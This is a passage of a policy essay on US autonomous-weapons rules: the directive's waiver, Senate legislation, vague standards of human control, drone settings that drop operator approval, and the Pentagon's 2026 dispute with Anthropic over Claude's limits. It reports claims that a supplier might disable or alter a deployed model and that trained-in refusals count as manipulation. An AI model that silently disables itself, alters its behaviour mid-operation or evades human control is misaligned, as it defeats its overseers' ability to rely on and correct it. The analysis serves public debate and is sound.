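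The same doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for following the law of war, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons.

A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine is consistent with this because it describes what commanders may need later, while the official was describing the present. But the official's statement goes well beyond Directive 3000.09, which does not require a human in the loop, and it is easier to abandon than the directive because it was only made to a reporter.

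A chapter about the future guides officers on what to prepare for, even though it does not authorise any weapon and armies often write about methods they never adopt. The American navy's pre-war studies of submarine warfare had no legal force either, but they prepared the navy to drop the prize rules.

### The Senate's attempt to make it law

Congress could remove the directive from the Pentagon's control by making it a statute. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, recommends in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress enact the revised rules on weapons once the Pentagon has issued them.

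In June, without waiting for the revision, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill, largely following a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft would write the existing senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a database of failures and near misses. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

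The draft is also more detailed than the directive about what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read strictly, those terms would rule out the drones in the forest, because nobody could supervise a drone that had lost its link. The records would also give investigators information that they often can't get from wreckage.

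The Arms Control Association does not mention whether the draft keeps the urgent-need waiver. If the waiver remains, the Deputy Secretary could still skip the review in wartime, now with Congress's permission. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

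The bill then became caught up in a dispute over the war with Iran. On 14 July a motion to begin debating it failed in the Senate by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because they did not want to support the war (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Staff have been negotiating a compromise between the two bills since September.

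Negotiators had not finished as of 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026), so the fate of the rules on autonomous weapons was still open. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) did not list these rules among the main disputes, and named total spending and Iran as the hardest. That could help the rules survive, though negotiators can also drop a provision that nobody is fighting over.

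Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final version before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The rules would probably return in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. A statute would be harder to abandon than a directive, since a wartime government would need both chambers to repeal it. But Congress usually gives presidents much of what they ask for at the start of a major war.

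### Safeguards and delay

The safeguards that a waiver leaves in force depend on people having the time and staff to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. NPR described the results in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

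Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample. Some were not weapons, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the non-binding principles, which come from a 2021 memo. The answers about monitoring are still a concern, because the directive requires the services to monitor autonomous weapons for changes that call for new tests. The GAO also found that the division responsible for teaching staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations but had not acted on them by 22 October.

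Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in January that the danger of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this thinking to weapons that shoot down drones. Approving officials must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. An official who refuses a request must give a signed explanation, and anyone who waits more than 30 days for an answer is to notify Hegseth's office, ExecutiveGov reports. Legal reviews should normally take no more than ten days. A corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote in it that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

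The memo does not weaken the senior review. It concerns defence against machines, much of which the directive exempts. It also leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged, according to the department's press release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. There is also a good case for the memo, because a base commander with hostile drones overhead should not have to wait months for permission to use a radio frequency.

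The memo does show which decisions the department wants explained. An official who rejects a counter-drone weapon has to justify the decision in writing, but the directive does not require written reasons from a Deputy Secretary who waives the review of an autonomous weapon. If the updated directive took the memo's approach, a reviewer who wanted more tests on a drone that targets people would have to justify the delay.

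### Are exceptions visible or just easy?

Supporters of the waiver can argue that any rule for a major war must allow exceptions. Without a waiver, officials under pressure might ignore the directive, or stretch the word "semi-autonomous" to cover the weapon they wanted, as British ministers stretched "military objective". A waiver at least requires a known official to make a decision about a particular weapon. Other weapons still need review, and if the drones killed civilians, investigators would know whom to question.

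A waiver, like the controls on gas, keeps the decision away from field commanders. A record of waivers would also make it easier to return to the rule, because officials would know which weapons had not been reviewed.

Human Rights Watch treats the waiver as a loophole. The directive allows weapons that target people if they pass the senior review, and the waiver removes that review. The organisation wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. Its objection is stronger for the 2023 text than for the 2012 one, since a single official can now request a waiver. Waivers also keep exceptions only partly visible, since the Pentagon and, eventually, the defence committees know of them, but the public and other governments may never hear of them.

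The waiver would do the most damage if officials used it routinely. A single emergency waiver for one drone would leave the American commitment largely intact, but the directive sets no limit on the number, and if every new autonomous weapon received one, the review would no longer apply in practice. An expiry date would address much of this concern without much harm to military operations. A commander who still needed the drones after 90 days could ask again, and by then the service would have combat results to show the reviewers.

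## Whether human control is a clear enough line

A few officials in Washington, and eventually Congress, would know how often the Pentagon used its waiver, while an enemy would see only the attacks. If two states at war are to hold each other to human control without negotiating, the limit has to work as a focal point. Both sides must have the same understanding of where it lies, and each must be able to see when the other crosses it, even slightly. The rule "no gas at all" met these conditions fairly well.

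### What an enemy can see

Soldiers cannot tell whether a drone attacking them has a pilot, and a dispute from Libya shows that this can be hard to establish even afterwards. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described Libyan government forces using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating troops without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, denies this, and Just Security still presents the matter as disputed. An army under attack would have far less time to investigate than the UN's experts had.

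A wreck with no antenna or cable suggests that software chose the target but, as with the V2U, does not prove it. An army could also watch for drones that keep searching and striking where jamming has cut every radio link. It would have to observe many attacks to be sure, and meanwhile the side that had dropped human control would keep its head start.

### Three phrases, many meanings

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was never meant to be a fixed line. At the Geneva talks in 2016, the American delegation argued that no single standard fits every case and that "flexible policy standards" are necessary, according to *CCW Report*, a disarmament newsletter published by Reaching Critical Will. The group found it unclear where Washington thought the boundaries lay. The United States gave its reasons in a 2018 working paper for the talks, *Human-Machine Interaction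 in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It wrote that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of one weapon, and that less human involvement is sometimes better. Its examples include the Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any human gunner could.

Requiring an appropriate level of human involvement is sensible in an internal rule, because an officer who is unsure what is appropriate can ask a superior. An enemy can't do that, and almost any level of involvement could be called appropriate for some weapon. In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Good faith would be even harder for an enemy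 to judge, since it depends on what the commander was thinking.

"Meaningful human control" has far more supporters, with over 70 states backing a binding standard along these lines at the same session. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2020) had earlier estimated that at least three-quarters of states in the talks focused on human control, and argued that "control" is a stronger word than "judgment". But states agree on the words more than on what they require. China's diplomats insist that weapons stay "always under human control". Yet, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Beijing would ban only a weapon that has all five characteristics on its list, which fits a person supervising the weapon better than a person approving each target.

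Two enemies could therefore fight very differently and each believe it was keeping its promise of human control. One might have an operator confirm every target, while the other had an operator who could press a stop button.

The American delegation has made a similar criticism. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the talks, warned that some delegations "may be using the same term to mean different things". The United States' *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) expressed doubt that "meaningful human control" was a helpful phrase, partly because people shape a weapon's behaviour from its design onwards and not only at the moment of attack. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

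"A human in the loop" is the simplest of the three phrases, and people use it unprompted. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on drone defences, said Pentagon policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". General Mike Murray said that a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against people, and thought this was well within current policy. Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no such requirement exists and that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

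Allen took this as evidence of confusion. It is also slight evidence of a focal point, since two senior officers had replaced a vague written standard with a clear one that nobody had given them. But they served in the same army, and Pelini's "at some point" leaves open which decision the person makes. The American HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell can already detect a type of target, such as enemy radars, and guide themselves to it. The United States maintains that firing one does not hand the decision to a machine. If being in the loop means approving every target, armies have fielded weapons outside the loop for decades. But a swarm of drones sent to hunt through a forest is also in the loop if approving the launch is enough.

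### The tanks that scatter

An example in Just Security tests the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack is semi-autonomous at launch, because a person has selected a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has broken up and the tanks are hiding. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

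The case for letting the weapons follow the tanks into a wood is that the commander has already chosen those tanks as targets, and their moving does not undo the choice. Similarly, a pilot who has fired a homing missile at an aircraft does not need to choose the aircraft again when it turns.

But the software probably recognises a type of tank, not the company it belongs to. If another unit with the same tanks is nearby, the drones cannot tell the two apart and could attack any tank of that type in the area. That area could exceed 300 square kilometres within 20 minutes of the sighting, because tanks that scatter at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away in any direction by then.

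The surroundings have changed as well. The commander weighed the danger to civilians when the tanks were in a column, but one may now be parked beside a farmhouse. The United States accepts that an attack on authorised targets can become "unintended" if the facts change significantly after authorisation, and gives a new ceasefire as its example. It is unclear whether a scattered formation would count. If the drones then broke the law of war, it would also be unclear how responsible the commander who approved the original target would be.

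The 2012 directive dealt with a similar problem in missiles that lock on to a target after launch. It classed them as semi-autonomous if crews used tactics that made it likely only the chosen targets would be in view when the seeker switched on. By the same test, it is reasonable to say that a person has still selected each tank the swarm hits if the drones search a small area where reconnaissance has found no other tanks, but that the software is selecting if they search 300 square kilometres with other units in it.

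The answer changes somewhere between those two cases, but there is no obvious place to draw the line. A three-kilometre limit would be no more natural than a two-kilometre one, and the tank crews would see the same drones either way.

### Erosion without a breach

Suppose the army allows the narrow search. A few weeks later, staff officers find it quicker to name a whole enemy battalion as the target group than a single formation. Then they let the drones wait for tanks to come out of hiding. The Israeli Harpy can already circle over a region for up to nine hours waiting for a radar to switch on, according to CSIS. When the enemy spreads its tanks out further, the army widens the search area. The Pentagon's directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search of an entire valley is complying with it.

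No single step in this sequence looks like abandoning human control. British ministers likewise widened the meaning of "military objective" in steps, none of which looked like abandoning the limit on bombing. An enemy would notice heavier losses but could attribute them to better drones.

Human approval can also become a formality even when it is required. Early in the Gaza war, Israel used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, cite reports that operators often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and that roughly one identification in ten was wrong. The Israeli military disputes that software decided who was a target. At the reported pace, an officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, and 18 of them would be mistakes if one in ten were wrong and he caught none of the errors.

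The American standard of human judgment addresses automatic approval better than "a human in the loop" does. The United States wrote in 2018 that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment", even with full control of the weapon. But only someone inside the command post could time the approvals to check for this.

Clearer wording would slow some of this drift within one army. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon spell out how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be, so that American officers would at least know what to do about the scattered tanks. An enemy would learn much less from the definition, especially if it kept changing. The June 2026 memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update its directive also required annual reviews afterward to keep up with AI. Annual revision is good practice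 for a technical policy, but opponents can hardly agree on a line that one of them may redraw every year.

### Counting targeting software as a weapon

Discussions of autonomy usually focus on the drone or missile, but a separate system may choose the target. An army can use software that combines reports from many sensors, ranks targets and assigns a drone to each. Considered alone, the drone seems semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it was given, but no person selected that target.

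In a 2026 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one. Such software would then need the same senior review as a self-targeting drone. They argue that this follows the directive's logic, because its definition is already based on the human's role in choosing targets, not on what the weapon is made of.

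The proposal closes a gap. Without it, an army could have a server choose targets and truthfully report that it owned no drones that choose them. However, the proposal urges American forces to begin experimenting with autonomy now rather than slow down, and warns that Russia is already learning from combat.

The definition would also miss software like Lavender, which recommends targets for an officer to confirm, because the officer's confirmation counts as "further intervention" however brief it is. Widening the definition to include such software would not help an enemy recognise a breach, since a program in a headquarters is harder to observe than a drone.

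### Sharper lines

Some proposals replace the vague standard with definite duties. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) proposes that the Pentagon codify certification, authority, restriction and accountability for autonomous weapons. Such rules would let a superior or an investigator check who had released a weapon and under what limits, but an opponent would have no visible sign of compliance.

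Limits on what a weapon may attack are easier to monitor than human control. A News reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. An enemy could not judge how predictable a weapon was, but people and equipment are different kinds of target. The Pentagon already makes this distinction in its exemptions for defensive weapons, which apply only if the weapons select equipment as targets.

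A soldier who sees a drone chase a lone man still does not know whether it has a pilot. The rule would be easier to check if it also covered hardware, for example by requiring any drone that attacks people to keep a link to an operator. Wreckage with no antenna or cable would then be evidence of a breach. A dishonest army could fit an antenna it never used, and a drone without a link could still destroy a truck full of soldiers, because the rule would count the truck as equipment. Jamming is a more serious problem because it can cut radio links, which would give armies a strong reason to break the rule just where it mattered.

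A limit that confines a weapon to a particular military objective is much better than one that sets a number of minutes or square kilometres, because any such number is arbitrary. The United States gives the example of a weapon programmed to stay inside an enemy headquarters complex, which it compares to artillery fire on the same ground. The choice of individual targets matters less there, because a person has already judged the whole area to be a military objective. But the enemy cannot see a boundary or a timer that exists only in software.

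A boundary that both sides can find on a map, such as a coastline, a river or the edge of a city, would be a clearer line than human control. If two enemies kept autonomous weapons to the open sea, a self-guided attack on a town would stand out. They would still have to work out how the weapon had chosen its target, but they would learn more from one suspicious attack outside the agreed area than from a hundred on a crowded front. Of the limits on conventional weapons, this is the one an enemy could most easily recognise. It would also leave armies free to use autonomous weapons wherever both sides had agreed to allow them.

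The clearest line on record concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. On other military uses of AI, the presidents agreed only to consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague for either to prove that the other had failed to do it.

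The nuclear statement is clear because nuclear weapons are already treated differently from all others and very few people can order their use. But an enemy could not recognise a breach, because a missile launched by software looks the same as one launched by a president. This matters less than it does for drones, since neither leader gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and each has reason to keep control whatever the other does. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and wants its retaliation to be automatic.

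The statement could also erode in the same way as approval of drone strikes. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning and analysis that come before it. A president with a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack detected by software might have little more chance to exercise judgment than an officer with 20 seconds for each name.

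## Autonomy that can be switched on in software

Many weapons that wait for a person's approval could attack without it after a software change. Just Security reports that some can already operate fully autonomously, and that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Japan had to make twenty new turrets to convert its Mogami-class cruisers, but a drone that can find and recognise targets needs no new hardware to attack without approval, and it looks the same to the enemy after the change.

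### One weapon, three settings

Such a drone has a sensor, usually a camera, that supplies a picture. A classifier, which is software trained on examples, labels the objects in the picture and gives each label a confidence score. An engagement rule sets which labels count as targets, how high the score must be, and where and when the drone may attack. A consent setting determines what happens once an object meets the rule.

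Suppose the rule requires a score of at least 90 per cent, and the classifier labels a parked vehicle a tank with a score of 93 per cent.

- **Ask first.** The drone sends the picture to its operator and attacks only if the operator approves. The Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous.
- **Attack unless stopped.** The drone alerts its operator, waits for perhaps 15 seconds and then attacks. It is now an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.
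- **Attack.** The drone dives at once, as a fully autonomous weapon.

The camera, the classifier and the rule are the same in all three cases, and one setting can in practice become another. If an army cuts the waiting time from 15 seconds to two, the operator still formally supervises but has no time to study the picture. If a jammer cuts the link to a drone that attacks unless ordered to stop, the order cannot reach it, and the drone is fully autonomous until the jamming ends, unless its software makes it turn back.

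Air-defence crews have used settings like these for decades. The crew of an American Patriot missile battery can approve each launch or let the computer launch by itself while they watch. Crews of warships with the Aegis system can also write rules in advance, such as one that lets the computer engage anything approaching above a certain speed. Automatic modes exist because a large salvo of missiles would arrive faster than people could approve the launches needed to stop it. The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

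During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery's computer misclassified a British Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew, with about a minute to decide, approved the launch. On 2 April another battery fired at a US Navy F/A-18 because, by later accounts, it was still in automatic mode when its crew readied the launchers. So an automatic setting can take effect by mistake, and human approval gives little protection if the crew simply trusts the computer.

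The Switchblade 600, a small attack drone from the American company AeroVironment, has depended more on its pilot. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even after losing the control link, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Following a chosen vehicle is much easier than finding one, so those versions would probably have needed new software as well as a new setting to find targets on their own.

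Anduril's Altius drones come closer to needing only a new setting to attack without approval. Through the company's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and hunt as a swarm under one operator, who reportedly makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security attributes that limit both to the system's design and to the procedures for using it. An order could remove a limit that exists only in procedures, while one built into the design might need a new software release. Requiring approval reduces a swarm's advantage, because an operator whose ten drones find targets in the same minute has six seconds for each.

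### What takes longer than the switch

Changing the setting might take minutes for one drone and days for a whole force. Testing takes longer, because an army needs to know how the software performs when nobody catches its errors.

Suppose a drone flies over 100 vehicles, of which five are military. Its classifier recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian ones for military. On average it will flag between four and five military vehicles and about five civilian ones. An operator who looks at each picture can reject most of the mistakes, but without an operator about half the attacks would hit civilian vehicles. Over a stretch of front where almost every vehicle is military, the same software would make few mistakes of this kind. Good test results in one place therefore do not reliably predict results in another.

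Troops also need new training. An operator who used to judge pictures would instead choose an area, a time and a number of drones, and friendly units would have to know where the drones were searching for targets. Commanders and lawyers would need to rewrite the rules of engagement to specify who may release the drones and where. An army whose pilots can fly 100 attacks a day needs 100 drones a day, but if attacks no longer required pilots, it could use up its stock in a week.

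Much of this work can happen before anyone changes the setting. While operators still approve every attack, the army can record what the software would have done alone and compare it with what the operators decided. After several thousand attacks, commanders would know how often the software's choices differed from the operators' and which were right. Ukrainian commanders kept people in control largely because they distrusted the software, and these records could remove that distrust. To outsiders, the trial would look like ordinary semi-autonomous fighting.

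The Pentagon's directive partly covers weapons whose autonomous mode is switched off. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode, so a drone with such a mode should go through the review before troops receive it, even if the mode is unused. A manufacturer could avoid this review by leaving the mode out and keeping it ready as a software update. The update would then need a review or a waiver when war came.

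### An enemy who cannot see the setting

In the simple model of reciprocity, a side gains overall by breaking a limit first only if the enemy is slow to retaliate, taking more than 20 weeks in the earlier example of a 100-week war. The enemy may never discover a changed software setting, in which case the side that changed it would gain for all 100 weeks without retaliation.

The setting can cause trouble even if nobody changes it, because the enemy may believe that somebody has. Suppose a government expects its own breach to leak within ten weeks but cannot see the enemy's settings. If it were sure that the enemy still required approval, it should keep its promise, since a breach would gain it 40 points and then lose it 90.

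The government may suspect that the enemy has already dropped approval. It loses 4 points a week if it is the only side still requiring approval, and 1 point a week if neither side does. If the suspicion is right, dropping the promise reduces its losses by 3 points a week, or 300 over the war. If the suspicion is wrong, dropping the promise loses it 50 points. On average, the government therefore does better by dropping the promise if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the enemy has already dropped approval.

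The numbers are invented, but an army could easily come to think there was a one-in-seven chance that its enemy had switched on autonomous targeting. If its jamming no longer stops enemy drones, they might be using fibre-optic cables, better radios or software that picks its own targets. In August 1940 Britain retaliated for stray bombs on London without knowing whether Germany had meant to drop them there.

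The model assumes that an army gains by dropping human approval. An army whose classifier often confuses its own trucks with the enemy's would be worse off, whether or not the enemy found out about the change.

### Logs, sealed records and inspections

The obvious remedy is to record each approval. A drone's ground station could store the picture the operator saw, the time and the decision. The US Senate committee's draft would require records of how autonomous weapons select targets. Such a log helps an army's own commanders and courts, but an enemy has no reason to believe it.

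In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to make such records credible without publishing them. For each attack, an army would keep the full record secret and give an international body a short code computed from it, called a hash. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the record from the code. If the enemy later complained about an attack, inspectors could ask for that record, recompute the code and check that nobody had altered the record since the army submitted the code.

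The code cannot prove that the record was true when it was made. Software could enter "approved" by itself, or an operator could approve everything without looking. An army might also leave some attacks out of its records. The enemy could look for gaps by collecting wrecks and asking for the record that matched each serial number, but the army could blame a missing record on a lost link or a destroyed command post. Both sides would also need an international body that they trusted and could still reach during the war.

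Inspectors could instead examine the software on drones in a depot. But a technician could load a different version later the same day, and an army would not want enemy experts to study its classifier, because they might learn how to fool it. Inspections can also break down when the parties are not at war with each other. In August 2022, while the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors resume their visits under New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

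A physical lock would be harder to remove. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that need a code before the weapon can arm, and a drone's fuse could stay inert until its operator sent a fresh code. Inspectors could check the fuses in peacetime, and replacing them in thousands of drones would take far longer than changing a setting. But heavy jamming would block the code when the drone's army most wanted to attack, making the drone useless unless its operator controlled it through a cable.

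### Who holds the switch

An army can limit who may change the setting, even if it cannot convince an enemy that the setting is unchanged. If only a senior headquarters can issue the software that removes the approval step, operators cannot remove it themselves. An army can impose this limit without a treaty, and it makes accidents less likely.

The company that wrote the software might also control whether its autonomy is switched on. In February 2026 this possibility led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. Claude is more likely to be used to sort intelligence or propose targets at a headquarters than to steer a drone.

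The terms under which the Pentagon used Claude had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

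That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told its executives that their concerns were understandable but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave them three days to agree, or he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which he formally did on 3 March.

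### The case for each side

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The court described this as an offer to permit exceptions, but a commander could reasonably object to telephoning a supplier during a battle. Joel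 Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

The evidence did not support the fear that Anthropic could interfere with its models remotely. Once the company has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what the Pentagon asks it. The version for national security users records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Its ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, so the company could not have stopped the Pentagon from breaking the ban and might never have known. The government later stopped relying on the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test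 every new version before use.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had objected to a particular operation. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, writes that the company questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. In the court's narrower account, an unnamed executive commented to a software vendor about one operation, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

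### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction. |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | The judges refuse to suspend the second designation while they consider it. |
| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. |
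| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The judges uphold the second designation by two votes to one. |

In August Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she ruled that it did not extend to an open disagreement about contract terms. She also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own claim, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

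The law before the appeals court also covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

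Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its own restrictions openly and honestly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

The majority's reasoning could reach beyond language models. Under it, a drone maker that built in an approval step the Pentagon did not want might also be manipulating its product. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. She and another judge suggested that the unpredictability of AI justified the Pentagon's distrust, but unpredictability is also a good reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill.

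On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

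### The bar on disabling deployed AI

While the cases continued, Trump turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means". They must also end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

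The ban on remote shutdown makes military sense. Troops should not lose a system in battle because a company dislikes the war, and an enemy who broke into the supplier's network could shut it down the same way. The ban changes little for Claude, since Anthropic already had no way to shut the model down. The words "prevent use" might also cover a model that its maker has trained to refuse a task, though the memorandum does not specify this.

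The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. This is a much weaker requirement than having a person approve each attack.

Agencies can grant waivers to keep a software supplier that breaks these rules, but each waiver lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. The Pentagon can waive the senior review of weapons that select their own targets when there is an urgent need. Under the published rules, that waiver has no time limit and requires no report to the White House.

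### Suppliers' terms as a limit

Suppliers' terms are a weak limit on a determined government. The Pentagon can sign with a competitor, as Hegseth reminded Anthropic, or threaten to compel the company. Courts may also help suppliers less in wartime. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon secures AI "during an active military conflict".

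Replacing a supplier takes time, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. A supplier's refusal could therefore delay a new use early in a war if the software needed its help. But a government that already has a working model can break the contract and argue about it afterwards.

The terms are more useful as a warning to the public. The Pentagon had to ask before it could lawfully use Claude for autonomous warfare, and its request became public when Anthropic refused. Since January, Hegseth has required "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon will not need to ask suppliers who sign such contracts, so the public may not hear of the next change.

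There is a reasonable case that companies should keep some limits, because they know how their models fail. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that companies could not promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might put them on a blacklist, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But Anthropic's executives are unelected, and another company could drop the same limits to win a contract. Suppliers should be free to disclose what their products cannot do reliably and to turn down work without punishment, but a country should not depend on them for its rule on when machines may kill.

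Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends a kind of statute that could bind even the suppliers that accept "all lawful uses", because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

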